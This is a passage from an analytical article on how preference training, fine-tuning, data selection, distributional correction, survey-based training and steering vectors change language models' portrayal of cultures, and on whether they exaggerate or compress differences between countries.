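where β again controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. With β = 1, the model reproduces the respondents' shares. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it raises the odds to the tenth power. If 70% of people in one country and 60% in another prefer A, the model's shares are nearly 100% and 98%. A real difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to less than 2. If 60% prefer A in one country and 40% in the other, the shares are 98% and 2%, and a difference of 20 points grows to almost 97.

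Preference training of this kind always makes a country's people look more uniform. It also compresses the differences between countries when their majorities agree and exaggerates them when their majorities disagree. The low figure of 18% would make sense if most people in the five countries lean the same way on most of the dilemmas. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this, though, and real training stops well short of the ideal solution. The rejected answer here is a contrasting view on the same dilemma, unlike in the version of preference training that Li and colleagues adapted to classes, so the data contain no direct comparison between India and Japan.

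People from three of the countries also compared pairs of replies and chose the one that was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The probability that they preferred the trained model to the original was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result for Brazil could be due to chance. One participant called the replies "quintessentially Indian". We can't tell from these choices whether the replies were accurate or caricatured, because a reply that exaggerates a country's reputation could also seem more typical. Terracciano and colleagues found almost no relation between people's beliefs about their own national character and measured personality.

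For India, Agarwal and colleagues generated a second training set of equal size in the same way, but based it on invented personas instead of survey answers. Training on it reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the set based on the survey. Real survey answers were therefore more useful than a language model's guesses about people. The result doesn't show the effect of training on only the most distinctively Indian answers.

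### Correcting one group and shifting the others

Fine-tuning a model on one group can also change how it portrays groups that are absent from the data. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested this with the question "How important is God in your life?", answered from 1 to 10. People's real answers average 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. The researchers gave each model 63 personas from these countries, collected 100 answers per persona, and measured how far the distribution of answers was from the real one.

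For each of two models, they picked the five personas with the worst match. These were all American for Bielik, a Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen, a Chinese model. They then trained each model on its five groups' answers to questions unrelated to religion, using only each group's most common answer to each question. This is the opposite of selecting for distinctiveness, and in the breakfast example it would leave only the everyday breakfast.

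The table shows how much the distance from the real answers changed. A negative number is an improvement.

| Personas | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five trained personas | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Neither model changed significantly overall on personas outside the training data, because improvements for some countries offset the damage to others. Before training, the five personas on which Bielik did worst were all American. Afterwards they were all Chinese, and four of them were over 65. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved all of Bielik's answers upward, which suited religious Americans and Slovaks but not secular Chinese people.

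They suggest that Bielik learned something general about how Americans answer surveys, and that Qwen failed because it is smaller and its earlier training taught it to avoid dismissing religion. A simpler possibility is that both models, which learned to reply with a number, picked up a habit of giving higher numbers and learned nothing about religion. Qwen's answers for Chinese personas also moved upward, even though the Chinese answers it learned from were not meant to have that effect and the correct change was downward. Training a third copy on answers with the numbering reversed would test this explanation.

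The distance measure has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish exaggeration from compression. A model that moved the Chinese average down to 1.8 and the American one up to 7.7 would widen the real difference from 3.9 points to 5.9. A model that moved them to 3.8 and 5.7 would shrink it to 1.9. If only the averages moved, both models would be the same distance from the truth, one point per country. If everyone's answers moved up equally, the distances could change a great deal while the difference between the countries stayed the same.

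Together, the averages and spread of the simulated answers would settle the matter, though one survey question and three countries would still be a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The side effects show that selecting data for a single culture can improve a model's picture of that culture while worsening its picture of another. A test of the first culture alone would miss this damage.

### Selecting cultural data or labelling it

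A developer can also leave the data unchanged and tell the model which parts concern culture. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in *The Culture Funnel*. They used a language model to tag 5.6 million texts and found cultural content in 65% of a large web collection for pretraining, 12% of a popular fine-tuning dataset and less than 1% of a reasoning dataset.

For the selection approach, the researchers took a fine-tuning dataset of 3.1 million examples in many languages and kept only the 15% with a cultural tag. They then further trained a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on these examples. For the labelling approach, they trained the base version of the same model on the whole dataset, once unchanged and once with markers for culture, place, subject and task. They put the markers in the prompts and at the start of the answers, and randomly removed many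 of them so that the model would not depend on them.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without the extra training or the markers.

| Test | Training on the cultural 15% | Markers on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable behaviour in different countries (NormAd) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Everyday cultural knowledge (BLEnD) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Questions that tempt a model to use stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
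| Mathematics (MGSM) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Selection brought almost no improvement and harmed the model's mathematics, while the markers helped on three of the five tests. This comparison doesn't show that leaving the distribution alone is better, because the two approaches started from different models. Tiny Aya Global had already been extensively fine-tuned and scored 70.8% on NormAd, so it had less room to improve than the model trained without markers, which scored 65.4%. The markers' advantage also depends on how the model answers. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the markers lowered its score on the multilingual version of NormAd from 68.6% to 64.7%.

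The experiment is even weaker evidence about distinctiveness. The tag covers any cultural content, including a translation request or a sum in rupees, so the selected 15% isn't limited to what sets cultures apart. Without a model trained on a random 15% of the data, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the choice of examples and how much from further training on a smaller set. Each marker set also included the subject and the task, so the gains may not have come from the cultural markers.

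All five tests measure the share of correct answers. A model could gain a point for answering that people in G sometimes eat the emblematic dish, even if it would describe nearly everyone there as eating it. The stereotype test comes closest to measuring caricature. One of its questions describes two women arriving at a courthouse and asks which of them abstains from drugs, though the description doesn't indicate which. Training on cultural data alone left the overall accuracy on such questions unchanged. This is weak evidence that training heavily on cultural text doesn't by itself make a model more likely to apply stereotypes to individuals.

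Sahu and colleagues found that a model can make some use of labels about its data, but they did not test the more specific label suggested earlier, which would mark a text as a list of differences.

### Steering without naming the country

Steering changes a model's behaviour without training it. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. To make a steering vector, researchers run two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They then add this difference to the activations while the model writes:

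steered activation = ordinary activation + α × difference

where α (alpha) sets the strength. The vector is a contrast by construction, so if contrast always led to caricature, steering should produce it.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found nearly the reverse. They began by showing that models don't always use the local knowledge they have. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o said orange, as an American would, but it correctly said green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. In tests with Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, models usually gave the locally correct answer far more often when the prompt included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" than when only the language indicated the country. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed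 much of this gap.

Naming the country made the models' stories more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without the sentence about the country, and measured the average similarity between stories, where 1 means identical in meaning.

| Model | Language only | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
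| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

Naming a country made the stories more alike in every model, though the change for GPT-4o was about the size of the measurement uncertainty. A language model judge also rated the stories with a named country as more stereotypical. Veselovsky and colleagues report that steering kept the stories as varied as those written without a named country and reduced the stereotypes. They also found preliminary evidence for a general vector that moves the model towards the culture associated with the prompt's language.

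An idealized case shows why steering with a contrast needn't exaggerate. Suppose researchers take the difference between the activations with and without the country's name, and add it with strength α at the very end of the network, just before the model chooses a one-word breakfast. This multiplies each breakfast's share by its likelihood ratio raised to the power α. As with selected data, the effect depends on the model's starting shares.

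| Strength α | Emblematic dish, prompt without the country | Emblematic dish, prompt that names the country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 10% | 38% |
| 2 | 38% | 77% |

When the prompt doesn't name the country, the model starts from the shares found elsewhere, so steering at a strength of 1 brings it exactly to the country's true shares. The same vector makes the model exaggerate if the prompt already names the country or if the strength is above 1. Veselovsky and colleagues steered the model instead of naming the country, which corresponds to the middle column.

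In the ideal case, steering at a strength of 1 should give the same results as naming the country, so that case doesn't explain why steering did better. In practice, researchers average the vector over many prompts and add it in the middle of the network. The averaging may remove details specific to particular questions and keep a more general sense of place. Naming the country also gives the model a topic to write about, whereas steering adds no words to the prompt. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a typical name in the prompt often produced more realistic answers than an explicit label such as "Black man".

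Steering at a strength of 0.5 may also have moved the stories less towards the culture than naming the country did. They would then be more varied and less stereotyped only because they were less local. Veselovsky and colleagues report that the steered stories were more faithful to the culture, which counts against this explanation, but a language model again made that judgement. There were no stories by Turkish or Bengali writers for comparison. Thirty stories set in Turkey should resemble each other more than thirty with no fixed setting, so we would expect some of the rise in similarity from human authors too.

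The experiment is therefore good evidence that a method built on contrast doesn't have to produce caricature. But it doesn't show how accurate the steered portraits are, or that every steering vector would work as well. Sahu and colleagues point out that the results of later steering methods (Han and colleagues, 2025; Khanuja and colleagues, 2026) often depend on the data used to derive the vector. A vector for G built from festival menus instead of ordinary mornings could make the emblematic dish too common, even at moderate strength.

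Testing this would take little compute, because a vector's strength can be adjusted without retraining the model. Researchers could derive one vector from a country's most distinctive traits and another from a random sample of its traits, then raise the strength α in small steps and ask the same survey questions at each step. For each vector, they could record the strength at which the difference between countries first matches the real one, and how much variety remains within each country at that strength.

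## Ways to teach a culture without distorting its frequencies

Every method for preserving a culture's frequencies needs outside information about how common its traits are. This can be a sample of ordinary text, a single percentage, survey results, or the answers of individual respondents. More detailed information is available for fewer cultures.

### Drawing text in proportion

Weighting a general collection of text by the likelihood ratio recovers a group's true shares, as the breakfast arithmetic showed. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) turned this principle into a practical method, DSIR. A developer supplies a huge raw collection and a small target sample of the kind of text the model should learn from. DSIR then works in three steps.

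1. It counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the target sample and in the raw collection. To save memory, it sorts them into 10,000 groups and keeps one count per group.
2. From these counts, it estimates how probable each raw document would be as target text and as raw text. The first probability divided by the second is the document's weight.
3. It draws documents at random, with chances proportional to their weights, and never draws the same document twice.

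The random draw protects the frequencies. Suppose a general collection describes 100,000 breakfasts, of which 2,000 are the emblematic dish. Keeping the 1,000 breakfasts with the highest weights would leave only the emblematic dish, while drawing 1,000 at random in proportion to the weights gives about 700, 200 and 100 of the three breakfasts, as in G. The selection has to be much smaller than the collection, because drawing 50,000 breakfasts in the right proportions would take 5,000 descriptions of the dish, and there are only 2,000.

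The developers of GPT-3 instead trained a classifier to separate formal text from ordinary web text, and mostly kept the web pages that scored highest. Xie and colleagues point out that this favours the most typical examples of the target, and that adding noise to the threshold doesn't guarantee any particular distribution. A developer who already has a classifier for text from G could keep it and change only how they select documents. If the classifier gives a document a probability f of being target text, the developer can draw documents at random, weighting each by f ÷ (1 − f).

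The published tests provide little evidence about frequencies. Xie and colleagues gave RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, further training on 25 million selected passages and tested it on eight classification tasks. The average scores out of 100 were 83.76 for DSIR, 83.65 for keeping the top-scoring passages, 83.46 for manual curation and 82.58 for random selection. The gap between the first two is negligible, since results on some tasks varied by several points from run to run. The tasks measure only whether the model picks the correct label, so it could do well even after training on a badly distorted mixture.

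*Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (Gu, Chen and Li, 2025) later compared DSIR with random selection and with a variant that compares the meaning of whole passages instead of counting words. DSIR did best on five of six language tasks. But because they lacked computing power, the researchers replaced only 47,000 of DSIR's 1.7 million passages with the variant's choices. The variant's training set was therefore about 97% the same as DSIR's, so the result is weak evidence about which of the two methods is better.

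For a culture, the choice of target text probably matters more than the rule for drawing examples. Xie and colleagues found that choosing the worst-matched target for a task lowered scores by 6% on average, and by 30% in the worst case. If the target sample for G consists of travel blogs, DSIR will reproduce the proportions found in travel blogs. Even diaries from G would pass on their writers' reporting bias. DSIR also counts words and word pairs, which does little to separate "I always eat it" from "I never eat it", so it matches how often people mention the dish rather than how often they eat it.

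### Correcting a known frequency

A developer who knows the real percentage can correct the model directly. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the distribution that has the required frequency and otherwise stays as close as possible to the model's own. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. The solution for one trait has a simple form:

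corrected share ∝ model's share × e^(λφ)

Here φ (phi) is 1 for a text that contains the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and λ is the number that produces the required frequency. This λ is unrelated to the blurring in the earlier section. With several traits, the exponents add up.

Suppose a model gives three breakfasts in G shares of 78%, 20% and 2%, and the developer knows that the third, the emblematic dish, should have 10%. Correcting that share leaves 90% for the other two, which split it in their original ratio, so the new shares are about 72%, 18% and 10%. The second breakfast is now slightly too rare, because the correction didn't use its true share of 20%. Adding that share as a requirement would make all three figures right.

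The same correction works on a model that caricatures the culture. It moves shares of 47%, 15% and 38% to about 68%, 22% and 10%. If the model is already accurate, λ is zero and the correction changes nothing. This is an advantage over training with a fixed amount of contrast, which makes an accurate model exaggerate.

In practice, the corrections fell short. Khalifa and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote short biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. They asked for 50% and got about 36%. In another test, they set four targets at once:

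| Subject of the biography | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.3% |
| Art | 10.0% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The formula assigns a weight to a complete text, but a language model writes one token at a time, so it needs a second round of training to imitate the corrected distribution, which is the difficult part. The two subjects that had to become less common came close to their targets, but the two that had to become much more common did not. Toning down a caricature may therefore be easier than teaching a model about a practice it mentions too rarely, though four targets in one old model are weak evidence.

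Ordinary reward training is no substitute, because rewarding each text that mentions a trait can't set a target such as one text in ten. It pushes the model towards mentioning the trait every time. When Khalifa and colleagues rewarded very positive text, a model trained with one established method produced the same sentence in 4,418 of 10,000 attempts.

Correcting a trait's frequency also requires a reliable way to detect the trait in a text and a suitable target percentage. The 50% target for women was a choice rather than a measured share, and the same mathematics can make a model match a wrong percentage just as easily.

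### Training on whole distributions of answers

Surveys provide many percentages at once. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 American poll questions with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, education and religion. They trained models to give each possible answer a probability equal to the share of the group that chose it. The loss is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lowest when the model's distribution is identical to the group's.

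They also tried other ways of presenting the same survey results to Llama 2 7B. The table shows the average distance between the model's answers and the group's on poll questions outside the training data. The distance depends on how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, for the two sets to match.

| Training data | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.173 |
| Only the most common answer | 0.163 |
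| 100 copies of each question, with answers in their real proportions | 0.107 |
| The exact share of each answer | 0.106 |
| For comparison: a random resample of the real respondents | 0.031 |

Training on only the most common answer produced about 15% of the improvement that came from training on each answer's exact share. Repeating each answer in proportion to its share worked almost as well as giving the exact shares, so the format hardly matters as long as the data includes the minority answers.

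The remaining distance was largest for small groups, at about 0.16 for both Hindus and Muslims. Part of this is sampling noise, because the polls reached so few people in these groups that even a resample of the same respondents differs by 0.08 to 0.09. Beyond that noise, the model's error is about the same for them as for the average group.

Suh and colleagues also checked whether the model distinguished between groups. People with similar levels of education tend to give similar answers. The trained model reproduced this pattern, even for education levels missing from its training data, while the untrained model did not. This shows that training improved the pattern of differences between groups, but it doesn't show whether the differences were the right size.

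*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained seven models on the distribution of World Values Survey answers in 46 countries, then tested them on other countries and other questions. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, training raised the average similarity to the real distributions from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. In eight African countries absent from the training data, similarity reached 0.88 on questions used in training and 0.78 on new ones.

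When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.79, so roughly four-fifths of this improvement came from learning how people in general answer such questions. All the models, including those trained on complete and undistorted distributions, showed smaller differences between countries than the survey did. Training also made the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct vary less across countries than before.

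Matching a country's average is even weaker evidence that a model captures the differences within it. da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models towards Germany or Mexico using one target answer per question, derived from national survey results. Training towards Mexico brought the models' overall answers for Mexico closer to the survey by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a score that combines the accuracy for each demographic group with the size and pattern of differences between groups fell by 0.010. One answer per question contains no information about how Mexicans differ from one another, so there was little reason to expect that score to rise.

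### When the same percentages give opposite results

Training on individual people's answers preserves more information, but the training method can still destroy it. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models predict how people from 12 countries answered the World Values Survey, given a description of about 60 words for each person. The table compares several ways of training Qwen 3.5 9B, with the within-group ratio in the last column.

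| Training | Correct answers | Within-group ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on people's answers | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| Preference training on people's answers | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Reward for matching the person's answer | 38.6% | 0.70 |
| Reward for giving answers that are common in the country | 47.5% | 0.21 |

The last method was meant to preserve the distribution by giving the model a larger reward for answers that more people in the country had given. But the average reward is calculated by multiplying the model's share for each answer by the true share and adding the results. A model maximises that sum by always giving the most common answer, which would also maximise Zhang and colleagues' measure of agreement. The loss that Suh and colleagues used is based on the same percentages but has the opposite effect, because its penalty grows without limit as the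 model's probability for an answer that people gave approaches zero.

The most accurate model in Ziaei's study was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 after preference training on the survey. It predicted 57.9% of answers correctly but kept only half of their real spread. In Nigeria it kept 11%, compared with 70% to 87% in the five Western countries.

A model that gives a single best guess for each description inevitably loses some spread, because two people with the same description can disagree. Ziaei estimates that even a perfect guesser would keep only about 31%. But at a temperature of 1, where a model draws answers according to its own probabilities, a calibrated model should keep all of the spread. Tulu 3 kept only 51%, and fewer than 4% of its answers changed. The earlier study by Zhang and colleagues left open whether the missing variety remained in each model's less probable answers,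 but in Ziaei's models most of it was gone.

Ziaei restored some of the variety by having the untrained Qwen model answer 5% of the questions. This raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 in Nigeria, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But the added variety comes from a weaker model that often answers differently, so it isn't evidence that the mixture can predict which Nigerians disagree with the majority.

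### Personas built from real respondents

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and give it better descriptions of people. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) took individual World Values Survey respondents' answers to the ten questions behind a well-known map of cultural values, and had a language model turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". To simulate Moldova, they sampled Moldovan respondents, showed a model one respondent's description at a time, recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer to a new question, and averaged those probabilities.

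Descriptions worked better when their wording discouraged the model from overgeneralizing, for example by inferring from someone's opposition to homosexuality that they held conservative views on everything else. Without this precaution, the errors grew.

Abels and colleagues tested 12 models on ten countries, nine of which lie at the edges of the value map. For most model-country pairs, their personas predicted the country's average answers better than prompts that gave only the country's name or a person's demographic details. The gains were largest for countries that are probably rare in training data, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality helped only a little, since the values already included most of that information.

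The answers were still much less varied than people's, so Abels and colleagues added a correction:

new share ∝ (model's share)^(1/T) × e^(βr)

T is a temperature, and a value above 1 evens out the shares. On its own, this would also move the average answer, usually towards the middle of the scale. The second factor, in which r is the answer's position on the scale, moves the average back. Suppose a model's shares for answers 1, 2 and 3 are 2%, 28% and 70%, so its average answer is 2.68. A temperature of 2 alone changes the shares to about 9%, 35% and 56% and lowers the average to 2.46. With the second factor, the shares become 3.6%, 24.8% and 71.6%. The average is 2.68 again, and the spread is slightly wider than at the start.

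This uses the same mathematics as Khalifa and colleagues' correction, with the average answer in place of a trait's frequency. Abels and colleagues chose T for each question from the results on all the other questions, and the corrected spread came much closer to the real one. The correction doesn't change any country's average, so it can't fix a difference between countries that the personas got wrong. It also works only for answers with a natural order, so it can't be used for breakfasts.

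The method's main drawback is that it requires individual answers from real people in the culture. A developer who has those can often look up the percentage directly, so the personas are useful mainly for questions the survey left out. Abels and colleagues tested the personas on only one survey, and its value map is well known enough that models may already have learned much about it.

### Base rates and ordinary mornings

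Without new mathematics, a collection of cultural facts could pair each distinctive trait with its base rate and the rate in a comparison group: "About 10% of people in G eat this dish for breakfast, compared with 2% elsewhere. Most people in both places eat the everyday breakfast." This would give the size of each difference, which Attia and Chudziak argue most text leaves out. Sahu and colleagues tested cultural markers that identified a text's topic and place but not how common its contents are, so their results don't show whether base-rate labels would work.

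A model trained with a label like this may answer "10%" when asked for the dish's share, yet still put the dish in half its stories. Texts about ordinary life would change the stories more directly, but it takes many of them. If the dish has a 38% share in 100 texts that favour it, adding 900 diaries with the true share of 10% lowers the overall share only to 12.8%. Reaching exactly 10% would instead take 280 additional texts about only the other two breakfasts. Using fewer distinctive texts usually takes less work.

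Because diaries follow real individuals over time, they also show how often the same person repeats a habit, which overall percentages leave out. If the emblematic dish makes up 10% of breakfasts in G, a tenth of the people might eat it every day, or everyone might eat it every tenth day. A character who had it on Monday will almost certainly have it again on Tuesday in the first case, but probably won't in the second.

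The data should also include people who dislike the dish, skip the festival or reject the majority's opinion, in proportion to their share of the population. A developer who pairs every follower of a custom with one dissenter will teach the model that half the population rejects it.

### Missing surveys and unsuitable groups

Many cultures have no reliable survey. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest round of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. That is roughly a third of the world's countries. The survey provides a translation for every first language spoken by at least 15% of a country's population, so people with a less common first language may have to answer in a different one. In a sample of 1,000, a community that makes up 1% of a country would contribute about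 ten respondents.

This is a serious obstacle to precise calibration, but preventing caricature takes much less precision. If 10% of a random sample of 100 people in G eat the emblematic dish, the true share probably lies between 4% and 16%. That range is wide, but it easily rules out 38%. A small survey can't show whether a model's figure should be 8% or 12%, but it can expose the kind of exaggeration that selection by distinctiveness might cause. The sample must be random, though, which is often harder to arrange than a large number of respondents.

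Countries are also poor stand-ins for cultures. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that using them may limit how far their findings apply to finer cultural groups. A national percentage can hide the fact that everyone in one region eats the emblematic dish while nobody in another has heard of it. Splitting the data by region, language or generation helps, but each split leaves fewer respondents per group. The value personas partly avoid the problem because they describe a person's opinions instead of using a national label.

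A distinctiveness score fixes the comparison group in advance, but the right group depends on the question. It is therefore better to store the share of people who eat the dish in each population than a ratio between two of those shares. If a model has learned that the share is 10% in G, and has also learned the shares in the neighbouring country and the rest of the world, it can make any of these comparisons.

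### Rare practices that matter

A model calibrated to real frequencies matches them across many texts, and calibration doesn't prescribe what any one text contains. Such a model may seem dull to a reader who wants to learn about G, because seven in ten of its breakfasts there are the same as everywhere else. But in ten stories with one breakfast each, it has about a 65% chance of including the emblematic dish at least once. A model that writes the everyday breakfast every time is bland, and it is also badly calibrated. A request for a story about a festival changes the relevant frequency, because people eat differently at festivals.

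A stronger objection is that frequency is a bad measure of importance. A language that 2% of a people still speak, or a ceremony that few families keep up, may matter a great deal even to members who don't take part. They could reasonably object to a model that almost never mentions it. However, the harm comes from presenting a practice as something everyone does. A model can describe the practice in detail, explain why people value it and still give its frequency correctly.

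Some evidence suggests that a model's knowledge of a group is separable from its portrayal of the group. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. In one version, the model answered as a person from a given country, and in another it predicted how such a person would answer. The paper scored each version from 0 to 1 on how much closer it came to the real survey answers than the model's default answer did.

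| Model | Answering as a person | Predicting a person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Three of the four models were more accurate when predicting than when role-playing, so role-playing left some of their knowledge unused. The improvements were small, partly because a single answer can never match a whole distribution. They were mostly on well-known differences, such as religion and gender roles, while questions about trust in institutions remained difficult.

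One survey question in Ziaei's study asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o answered "never" for every respondent it simulated, although Kenyans' real answers average 3.4. Ziaei recovered the missing variety by asking the model for the distribution of answers and sampling from it. A company may not want its assistant to defend wife-beating when it speaks as a Kenyan, but an organisation that works against domestic violence in Kenya would need the real figures.
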